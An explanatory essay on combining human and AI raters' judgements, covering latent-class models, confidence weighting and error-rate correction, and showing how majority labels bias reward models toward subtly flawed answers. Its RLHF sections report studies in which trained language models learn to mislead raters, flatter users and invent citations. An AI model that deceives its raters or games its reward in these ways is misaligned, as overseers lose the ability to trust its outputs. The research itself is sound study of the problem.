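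The majority vote in the first step can give the method a poor starting point. In the worked example, with three ordinary raters, the majority flags only 4.9% of outputs, although 20% contain errors. The second step would then estimate each rater's detection rate at about 70%, when it is actually 30%. If the raters judge independently and there are enough outputs, later rounds should correct this, though slowly. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) points out that most such methods start from majority answers and rely on the majority usually being right.

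#### What agreement can reveal about accuracy

It may seem surprising that anyone can estimate accuracy without a single known answer. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, show how in a simpler model, in which both answers are equally common and each rater has one accuracy, *p*. They define a rater's reliability as θ = 2*p* − 1, so a rater who guesses has a reliability of 0. For any two raters *i* and *j*, let *C*ᵢⱼ be the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If they judge independently, *C*ᵢⱼ = θᵢθⱼ. With a third rater, *k*,

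θₖ² = *C*ᵢₖ × *C*ⱼₖ / *C*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 82% of items, and rater 3 agrees with each of them on 66%. Then *C*₁₂ = 0.64 and *C*₁₃ = *C*₂₃ = 0.32. Rater 3's squared reliability is 0.32 × 0.32/0.64 = 0.16, so the reliability is 0.4 and the accuracy is 70%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 90% for raters 1 and 2.

However, raters with accuracies of 10%, 10% and 30% would agree as often as raters with accuracies of 90%, 90% and 70%, so the square root that gives each rater's reliability could be positive or negative. Choosing between the two requires assuming that the raters are right more often than wrong. Bonald and Combes require a positive average reliability and at least three raters who do better or worse than chance. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) notes that researchers typically assume an accuracy of at least one half,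 either for every rater or on average.

The assumption can be more demanding when raters have separate accuracy rates for erroneous and sound outputs. The guarantee in *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) holds only if, for every true label, raters are on average more likely to choose that label than any wrong one. The raters in the worked example give erroneous outputs the wrong label 70% of the time, so the guarantee does not cover them, though the method might still work.

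#### Four raters who never flag

Suppose five raters judge 100 outputs. Four of them never flag anything, and the fifth flags 20. At least two explanations are possible:

- Exactly 20 outputs contain an error. The fifth rater is a perfect expert, and the other four miss everything.
- No output contains an error. The fifth rater flags a fifth of all outputs by mistake, and the other four are always right.

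Under the first explanation, each output has a 20% chance of containing an error and drawing the fifth rater's flag. Under the second, it has a 20% chance of drawing a mistaken flag. Both give the recorded pattern of verdicts exactly the same probability, 0.2²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰. So does every other combination for which

*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f* = 0.2,

where *s* and *f* are the fifth rater's rates and *b* is the share of erroneous outputs.

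More outputs of the same kind would not help, because the four silent raters behave the same way whether or not there is an error. A program would still return an answer, but the answer would depend on its starting point. If it started from the majority vote, it would label all 100 outputs sound and treat the fifth rater's flags as false.

An adjudicator could settle the question by checking a few of the fifth rater's flags, whereas no number of further votes could settle it. If the adjudicator checked five flags and confirmed all of them, that would rule out the second explanation.

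#### When raters share a blind spot

When raters share blind spots, the Dawid–Skene model can favour the wrong explanation of their ratings. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model's key assumption as conditional independence, which means that raters judge independently of one another within each kind of output.

Suppose 20 of 100 outputs contain an error. All five raters flag the ten with noticeable errors, but only the fifth rater flags the ten with hidden errors. Nobody flags an output without an error. The first four raters therefore catch half the errors, and the fifth catches them all. If the first four each caught half the errors independently, they would often disagree about which ones, but they all flag the same ten.

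The model fits the verdicts much better if there are only ten errors, the first four raters are perfect, and the fifth flags 11% of sound outputs. Under the model's assumptions, this false account makes the verdicts 8²⁰ (about a billion billion) times as probable as the true one does. It labels all ten hidden errors as sound and lowers the weight of the only rater who found them.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without knowing who has the disease. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but was much better than treating one imperfect test as if it were always right. By the same logic, the Dawid–Skene model may still improve on a single rater's labels.

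### Removing raters who disagree with their colleagues

A developer may use a cruder version of the same idea by dropping raters who often disagree with the others. This catches raters who click at random, but it can also remove raters who find errors. The table shows how often three kinds of rater would agree with an ordinary rater from the worked example, if all judged independently.

| Rater | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Accuracy | Agreement with an ordinary rater | Cohen's kappa |
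|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 80% | 90% | 0 |
| Ordinary | 30% | 5% | 82% | 84% | 0.11 |
| Expert | 90% | 5% | 94% | 79% | 0.25 |

Agreement ranks the three raters in reverse order of accuracy. If the developer required 80% agreement, the expert would fail and the rater who never read an output would pass with the highest score. If the developer paid a bonus for agreement, all three would learn that flagging costs them money.

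The last column gives Cohen's kappa, a common measure that subtracts the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags. Kappa corrects the ranking here because approving everything produces no agreement beyond chance. But it still ranks the expert below the other raters when they all miss the same errors. In the example with ten hidden errors, the four raters who miss them have a kappa of 1 with one another, while the expert's kappa with each of them is 0.62.

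Passonneau and Carpenter sum up this weakness by saying that in agreement-based analyses "two wrongs make a right". They describe a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names, and each shared miss counted as agreement.

It is safer to screen raters with gold items or to check a sample of their lone flags. In the worked example, about 82% of the expert's flags are correct, compared with about 20% for a rater who flags at random. An adjudicator who checked 20 flags from each could easily tell them apart.

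### Weighting by confidence

Raters may know which of their own judgements deserve more weight. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked each person to decide separately which display contained a patch of higher contrast. When the two disagreed, they talked and made a joint decision. Pairs whose members had similar ability did better together than the better member did alone.

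The researchers explained the results with a model in which people convey how confident they are. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how sensitive each member is to differences in contrast. The pair's sensitivity is then

*a* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/√2.

Two equally able people together are about 1.4 times as sensitive as either alone. If one member has less than about 41% of the other's sensitivity, the formula predicts that the pair will do worse than its better member, and very unequal pairs did so in the experiments. An expert may therefore do worse when paired with a colleague who can hardly see subtle errors, because the colleague's confidence counts for too much.

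In 2012 Asher Koriat showed that combining two people's answers can beat the better member of the pair even if the two never talk. He paired people only for the analysis and, for each question, took the answer of whoever had been more confident. These answers were more accurate than the better member's on questions that most people got right, but less accurate on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat concluded that confidence reflects how widely others share an answer more than whether it is correct. Raters will therefore tend to be confident when they approve an output with an error that nearly everyone misses.

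#### Combining stated probabilities

A developer can ask each rater for the probability that an output contains an error, then either average the probabilities or convert them to odds and multiply the odds. Multiplying is appropriate if the raters have independent evidence. The next table applies both methods to a panel in which one rater is 95% sure of an error, assuming that half of all outputs contain errors.

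| Probabilities from three raters | Majority vote | Average | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 30%, 30% | Sound | 52% | 78% |
| 95%, 5%, 5% | Sound | 35% | 5% |

Both methods report an error if the two raters who missed it admit some doubt, but report no error if those two are as sure as the rater who found it.

*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods. The researchers asked 376 people online to judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, which produced 451,200 judgements. Participants had 20 seconds per claim to mark the probability that it was true. The researchers then drew smaller samples to see how accurate groups of different sizes would have been.

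| Method | Ratings per claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 1 | about 62% |
| Majority vote | 10 or more | nearly 70% |
| Average probability | 10 | about 73% |
| Average probability | 100 | about 75% |
| Average log-odds | 50 or more | about 77% |
| Average log-odds, corrected for each person | 50 or more | about 82% |

The last method used 600 claims with known answers to correct for each person's overconfidence and bias. A single correction for the whole group did not help, so the gain came from knowing how individuals differed. The researchers also estimated the individual corrections without known answers, using a method like Dawid and Skene's, and achieved similar accuracy.

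These figures are averages over all the claims, so they do not show how often a correct minority prevailed. They do suggest that stated confidence is worth collecting and works much better after correction. In the worked example, about 16% of the outputs a rater approves contain an error. If the rater always claims to be 99% sure that an approved output is sound, gold items would reveal the overconfidence, and the developer could replace the stated 1% chance of an error with 16%.

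Language models used as raters also need weighting. Sun and colleagues found that when they learned the weights from the models' verdicts alone, an overconfident model could get too much weight even if its judgements were poor. They added a training penalty to limit this.

### Choosing between AI and human raters

Confidence can also decide who rates an output. In the Google DeepMind study of factual accuracy, Jain and colleagues built an AI rater that searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable attempts that gave this verdict as its confidence. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people.

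The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences, more than either source alone, because people were better than the AI where the AI was unsure.

People did better still when the researchers showed them the AI's search results and selected quotations. Individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not fall on those it had got wrong. When the researchers also showed the AI's reasoning and verdicts, people relied on the AI too much and did worse where it was wrong. The combined system, using the majority verdict of people who had seen only the evidence, was right on 91.3% of sentences.

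That last gain of two percentage points may partly reflect practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate. The researchers also picked the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so it might work slightly less well on new ones.

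No person had a chance to correct roughly three-quarters of the combined system's mistakes. Based on the study's percentages, these were about 125 sentences on which the AI was confidently wrong. A developer could estimate the number of such cases by sending a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts to human raters, but only if those raters can see what the AI missed.

### Surprisingly popular answers

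People who notice a subtle error may also know that it is easy to miss. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy published a method that uses this knowledge. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, illustrates the idea with a geometry puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate? Most people divide 3 by 1 and answer three. The right answer is four, because travelling around the larger circle adds a rotation. The person who set the question for an American university entrance test in 1982 also got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can easily predict that others will say three, but someone who says three has no reason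 to expect anyone to say four.

For flags, the method compares the share of raters who flag an output with the average share they predicted, as Luo and Liu set out. Suppose ten raters judge an output. Three flag it and predict that 24% of raters will do so. The other seven approve it and predict 4%. The average prediction is

(3 × 0.24 + 7 × 0.04)/10 = 0.10.

In fact, 30% of raters flagged an error, compared with the predicted 10%, so flags are surprisingly popular. The method therefore records an error, although most raters saw none.

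The minority has to know that most of their colleagues will miss the error. If the three who flagged it thought it was obvious and predicted that 95% would flag it, the average prediction would be 31.3%, above the actual 30%, and the method would accept the output. Raters who find an error easily may not realise how hard it is for others, and their high predictions then make the method less likely to side with them.

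The opposite mistake is also possible. People who hold an unpopular false belief often know that it is unpopular. If three raters wrongly think that a medicine is dangerous and expect hardly anyone to agree, their flags will look just like those of experts. Qiu and colleagues note that such methods assume that people answer honestly, start from the same background beliefs and update them rationally. They think that a method would have to work without assuming honesty or shared background beliefs before anyone could realistically use it to supervise advanced AI.

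The number of raters also matters. In the worked example, raters flag 10% of all outputs. If they always predict that figure, the method rejects any output that more than 10% of them flag. This threshold works well with a large panel because it falls within the 5% to 30% range given earlier. With ten raters, it catches 85% of errors and rejects about 9% of sound outputs. With only three, a single flag is 33% of the panel, so the method rejects any flagged output and the predictions add nothing.

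The method may also help less when the raters are language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that it did no better than a majority vote among them. The paper's explanation is that the models were strong enough to usually be right, so there were few widely shared mistakes for the method to correct.

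## Preference data and reward models

Random mistakes in preference labels do limited harm, because a reward model averages over many comparisons. An aggregation rule that consistently errs in one direction does more harm, because the reward model learns the bias as if it were part of answer quality.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer gets a score, called its reward. If *d* is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then

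P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training works backwards from the labels and looks for rewards that make them as probable as possible. If a share *P* of the labels favours A, the best fit is

*d* = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

Suppose answer A reads better than answer B but contains a subtle error, while B is plain and correct. The 30% of raters who notice the error prefer B, and the other 70% prefer A. If the developer uses each rater's vote as a separate label, the reward model will score A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

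### How the aggregation rule changes the reward

The next table shows what happens over many pairs of this kind if the developer first merges the votes into one label per pair.

| Rule | Labels that favour A, the flawed answer | Reward advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Each vote is a separate label | 70% | A by 0.85 |
| Majority of 3 | 78.4% | A by 1.29 |
| Majority of 5 | 83.7% | A by 1.64 |
| Majority of 11 | 92.2% | A by 2.47 |
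| Keep only pairs on which 3 raters agree | 92.7% | A by 2.54 |
| One noticed and confirmed error among 3 raters decides | 34.3% | B by 0.65 |

With majority labels, A's advantage grows as more raters are added. A reward model trained on the majority labels of eleven raters per pair favours the flawed answer about three times as strongly as one trained on the separate votes. Discarding disputed pairs has much the same effect with only three raters, and it removes 63% of the pairs, including nearly all those in which a rater noticed the error.

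Only the last rule puts B ahead, because it gives a confirmed error more weight than a preference for A's style. At least one of three raters notices the error 65.7% of the time, so B leads by ln(0.657/0.343) ≈ 0.65 if the adjudicator upholds every correct objection. If the adjudicator upholds 80% of them and the label otherwise goes to A, B's lead shrinks to 0.10. A leads if the adjudicator upholds fewer than about 76%.

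Correct labels are not enough if the reward model cannot recognise the error. Suppose 20% of the better-written answers contain an error, 5% of raters object to a sound one by mistake, and the reward model cannot tell sound answers from flawed ones. It can then learn only how often the better-written answer wins. With separate votes, that answer wins 90% of comparisons and its reward is 2.20 higher. With three raters and a perfect adjudicator, the labels are much more accurate, but the better-written answer still wins 87% of comparisons and its reward is still 1.89 higher.

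### Why training makes missed errors more common

The developer next adjusts the language model to earn high rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If the language model was at first equally likely to give A or B, the formula has these results:

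| Rule for the labels | Chance of giving A when β = 1 | Chance of giving A when β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each vote is a separate label | 70% | 93% |
| Majority of 3 | 78% | 98% |
| One noticed and confirmed error decides | 34% | 12% |

With stronger training, a preference that 70% of raters shared becomes something the model does nearly every time.

Training also changes which errors remain. In the earlier example, raters flag noticeable errors 55% of the time and well-hidden ones 5% of the time. When votes are treated as separate labels, an answer with a noticeable error scores 0.20 lower than a plain, correct answer, while one with a hidden error scores 2.94 higher. If both kinds of error are equally common before training, hidden errors are about 23 times as common as noticeable ones afterwards, even with β = 1. The average detection rate falls from 30% to about 7%, although the raters'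 ability is unchanged. A detection rate measured on one version of a system may therefore be too high for the next.

Adjudication reduces but does not remove this pressure. With three raters and a perfect adjudicator, an answer with a noticeable error scores 2.30 lower than the correct one, but an answer with a hidden error still scores 1.79 higher, because in 86% of cases no rater raises an objection for the adjudicator to confirm.

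#### The experiments of Wen and colleagues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

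Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about stories and had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The other was trained on people's judgements of arguments about these stories. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program.

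| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Raters approved more of the model's outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares how convincing their wrong answers were.

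If raters judged independently and all errors were equally noticeable, a majority of three raters would have caught about 55% of the wrong answers in the first row before training and 21% afterwards. Under these assumptions, majority voting improves on a single rater only when each rater catches more than half of the errors, and the detection rate fell from just above half to well below it.

After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to fault. On the story questions, the models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. Their faulty programs were more tangled, and some passed every test a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so their effort had not dropped. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it misled people far less often.

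#### A challenge to the experiments

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of its result. The language model saw only the first few hundred words of each story during training, usually too little to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could not check arguments against the text, and the language model could earn rewards only by sounding convincing.

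The critics corrected these problems in the experiment with the general reward model and also switched to a newer language model. Correctness then rose along with the reward. When they put the missing-text problem back into the new set-up, correctness was lower, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on other details too. They didn't repeat the tests on human raters or rerun the other two experiments.

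The original authors replied that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate raters with no time to check a long source. Some rating work is like this, but withholding the story means the experiments show only what can happen when the reward has almost no connection to the truth. They do not measure how large the effect is in a well-run project, where some raters and some reward models can detect some of the errors.

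#### Evidence since 2024

Later work supports parts of the mechanism without relying on the disputed code. Shapira and colleagues studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

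In one experiment, a language model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the reply with the highest reward was kept. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement with the user higher, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher. A reward model can therefore spread an error or remove it, depending on which answer it scores higher.

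Some of this bias may come from raters who missed an error. A rater who shares the user's misconception sees nothing wrong with an answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. They have not tested this, but having someone else label the answers would be an easy precaution.

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Anyone who reads a few answers can notice such flattery, but could still miss a subtle error such as a wrong dose.

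Invented citations are closer to the subtle errors that raters miss, because they look real until someone searches for them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 900 questions of twelve versions of openly available models, from before and after the later stages of training. Those stages raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources made the problem much worse in the later versions but not in the earlier ones.

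Naboulsi also built a preference model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the cited sources existed. It preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more, and a hurried rater might do the same. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards caused the models to invent sources is "possibly, but not proven". The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they did not have. The increase in invented sources was also no larger on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted that inventing one would be most tempting. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and comparing the results.

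### When the minority wants something different

All of this assumes that the 30% who prefer B have found an error. They may instead dislike A's tone, or disagree with the majority about what an AI system should say. In that case, a rule that lets one confirmed objection decide would let a few people's tastes or values override everyone else's.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish a 70–30 split over a hidden error from a 70–30 split over tone, because both give the majority's choice a score lead of 0.85. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models fail to account for divided opinion, and that most of the disagreement in its data came from unclear tasks or differences over style. For most disputed pairs in such data, it would therefore be a mistake to assume that the minority had caught an error.

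#### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne offers a way to decide when a minority's objection should prevail, by asking why a developer should care about raters' judgements in the first place. There are three possible answers:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases that the developer has no time to review. If they get one wrong by the developer's standards, the developer can overrule them.
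- **Evidence.** Raters help the developer find something out. They may provide evidence about a fact, such as a safe dose, or about what a community believes or finds offensive.
- **Authority.** Raters have a right to settle the question because they represent the public. Their decision counts because of who they are, and it need not track any correct answer.

A truth-seeking rule is clearly legitimate where raters provide evidence about facts. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. If one rater can prove that the dose is wrong, the two who missed the error have no legitimate claim to outvote that rater.

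The rule does not suit cases where raters provide evidence about a community's views. If 30% of people find a song lyric offensive, that percentage is the finding, and it would be lost if an adjudicator declared them right or wrong. The rule is equally unsuitable where raters have authority, because an adjudicator who can overturn their decision takes that authority away. Under the extension model, an adjudicator may uphold a single objection, but the standard is the developer's policy. This can settle a matter of tone without anyone having to claim that the policy is true.

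Coyne discusses whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. The result is a fact, but Coyne argues that the public should have a say in whether the model takes a stance. A developer can therefore determine whether a statement is true and still leave open whether the model should make it.

Coyne also suggests that reasoning like Condorcet's may justify a single yes-or-no label for factual questions. But the example does not meet Condorcet's conditions, because only 30% of raters notice the error. In such a case, treating raters as witnesses to a fact is a reason to examine their evidence rather than count their votes.

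#### Disagreement over hate speech

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined a dispute that looks much more like a difference of values. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three raters. Raters disagreed about nearly half of the posts in the training set. For 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

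Raters had also marked the words that justified their labels, which helps show whether some of them had overlooked something. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels for these 405 posts, 58% had more than half of their marked words in common, and some had marked exactly the same words. They had evidently seen the same evidence but applied different thresholds. Raters who miss a wrong dose, by contrast, have no reason to mark it.

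The researchers then trained one classifier on majority labels, another on the proportion of raters who chose each label, and a third to model each rater individually.

| Training labels | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Individual raters | 83% | 55% | 50% |

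Keeping the raters' disagreement made the classifiers less confident when they were wrong, but not more accurate. The lack of improvement in accuracy is partly unavoidable, because accuracy here means matching a single label that at least one rater had rejected. For disputes of this kind, the lower confidence is the more useful result.

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three raters per post, they cannot rule out that a dissenter misread the post. They tested small text classifiers, not reward models, so their suggestion that reward models inherit the same false certainty remains a hypothesis.

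#### Raters who disagree with themselves

A dissenting vote may reflect an unstable judgement rather than an error or a settled value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, then gave 0 to a reworded version of the request.

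In PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, 16.7% of paired ratings on equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out.

A developer could show raters a few items more than once and give less weight to anyone whose answers change. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this would produce better reward models. The method also would not identify the raters who catch subtle errors, because someone who approves the tenfold overdose every time is consistent. Repeating items would mainly help the developer avoid mistaking careless or improvised answers for a minority's values.

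### Separating facts from preferences

Coyne recommends that developers divide rating into separate dimensions and handle each in the way that suits it. For missed errors, that could work as follows:

1. Raters flag factual errors and broken requirements, and an adjudicator rules on the flags.
2. Raters separately say which answer they prefer in tone, length and approach.
3. The developer keeps all of these preferences, as proportions or by individual rater, and does not let the adjudicator overrule them.
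4. The developer trains separate reward models for correctness and preference, then decides how much each should count.

The wording of a question affects what raters report. Coyne notes that asking "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" elicits evidence, whereas asking what the system should be allowed to produce invites a decision. If raters are asked only which answer is "better", some will report errors and others their taste, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

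In the last step, the developer must choose explicitly how heavily to weigh factual errors against style, a choice that a single label leaves implicit. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A's style, which gives A a lead of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 on preference. The penalty for a confirmed error must then exceed 1.39 for B to score higher. Since three raters notice this error only 65.7% of the time, the penalty for each recorded error would have to exceed about 2.1 to offset A's lead on average. More checking cannot determine the right weight, because that is a question of values, as Coyne points out.

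#### What the procedure cannot separate

Some complaints involve both facts and values. A rater may call an answer about a medicine wrong because it omits a rare side effect. Whether the side effect exists is a factual question, but whether the answer should have mentioned it depends partly on how one weighs alarming the reader against being cautious. Complaints about misleading emphasis are similar, because every sentence in an answer can be true while the whole gives an impression that only some readers would call false.

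Unnoticed errors also affect preferences. A rater who has missed the wrong dose may prefer A because its precise figure seems helpful. Asking about style separately will not remove that effect. The developer could correct the confirmed errors and then collect preferences between the corrected answers, but this requires another round of rating and does not fix errors that everyone missed.

Someone must also decide which complaints count as factual. A developer that counts too many as factual can overrule objections to its values while claiming only to have corrected mistakes. Asking raters to mark the passages behind their judgements, as in HateXplain, offers a partial check. If raters on both sides mark the same passage and agree about what it says, the dispute is probably not about a missed error. If only one side noticed the passage, it is worth showing the others and asking them again.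 Those who change their minds had probably missed something, though some may just be deferring to the other raters.

### What developers have documented

Coyne's survey of published work found that the large developers took different approaches in 2022. In their paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This is a reasonable way to extend the researchers' judgement, but it could exclude someone who notices errors that the researchers miss. Anthropic did not select raters by agreement, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. DeepMind asked raters whether an answer had broken particular rules, which is closer to gathering evidence.

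These accounts give more detail on how developers chose and instructed raters than on what they did when only one rater objected, and practice may have changed since. Ghafouri and colleagues write that the usual approach is to train reward models to predict the majority label and to filter out or give less weight to items with high disagreement. In the worked case, both steps increase the flawed answer's lead.

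The advantage of adjudicated labels in that case was calculated, not measured in a training experiment. Wen and colleagues changed the reward but did not compare aggregation rules, and Shapira and colleagues used existing reward models. To test the advantage directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical reward models on the same rated pairs, labelled by majority vote for one model and by confirmed errors for the other. They would then compare the models on errors that neither set of raters had seen, including some that experts had needed a long time to find. They would also have to give both models the sources needed to recognise those errors. Otherwise the models might score the answers almost alike, even if the adjudicated labels were much better.

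## Evaluation: error rates, rankings and the number of raters

Developers also use rater labels to measure how often a system makes errors and to decide which of two systems is better. A test score averages over hundreds or thousands of labels, so one wrong label hardly changes it. But missed errors don't average out, because each one lowers the measured error rate. If raters notice one system's errors more easily than another's, the test can rank the two systems in the wrong order.

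### From flag rate to error rate

In the worked example, 20% of outputs contain an error, but a single rater flags only 10% of outputs. The observed flag rate combines correct and mistaken flags:

observed flag rate = *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f* = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

A developer who knows *s* and *f* can solve this for the true error rate:

*b* = (observed flag rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*) = (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.30 − 0.05) = 0.2.

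Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. It works only if raters flag erroneous outputs more often than sound ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If *s* equals *f*, the formula divides by zero.

The correction also works for a panel's labels if *s* and *f* are the whole panel's rates under its aggregation rule.

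| Rule | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Observed error rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 30% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Three raters, any flag | 65.7% | 14.3% | 24.6% | 20% |
| Three raters, majority | 21.6% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 20% |
| Three raters, all must flag | 2.7% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 20% |

The same outputs appear to have an error rate of anywhere from 0.6% to 24.6%, depending on the rule used to combine the raters' judgements. Two published error rates are therefore hard to compare unless both developers say which rule they used.

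A correct error rate doesn't mean that the individual labels are correct. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether the items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. It made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so the measured rate changed by only 4 percentage points. Labels that miss most errors can also make a good error detector look useless, as with the AI judge whose precision was 2% against unanimous human labels. Faulty test items cause similar problems, as SWE-bench Verified showed.

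#### How well a developer must know *s* and *f*

Dividing by *s* − *f*, which is 0.25 in the example, multiplies any inaccuracy in the flag rate by four. The estimates of *s* and *f* are also uncertain. If a rater flags 30 of 100 gold errors, *s* could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%, which gives a corrected error rate between 14% and 29%. If the same rater flags 5 of 100 sound gold items, *f* could be as high as 11%. The corrected error rate would then be negative, because the observed flag rate is only 10%.

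*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled items for estimating one of the judge's two rates on a film catalogue, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The model wrongly reported similarity in 3 of 94 known cases, or 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. Such a zero means there was too little similarity to measure, and some similar pairs may still exist.

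*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both rates, and a way to divide a budget of gold items to make that interval as short as possible. If a developer reports only the corrected figure, readers can't tell how imprecise it may be.

The correction fails completely when raters flag nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations where AI agents handled customers' transactions. In one batch the judge flagged no defects, which was compatible with almost any true rate. If such a judge flags one item in ten, the true rate may be between 29% and 56%. The paper treats that range as a rough illustration because it measured the judge's recall on defect patterns, not individual conversation turns.

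### When the worse model looks better

Suppose raters compare two models. Model A makes errors in 20% of its outputs, and raters notice half of them. Model B makes errors in 25%, but its errors are subtler and raters notice only a fifth of them. The false-flag rate is 5% for both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 25% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 20% |
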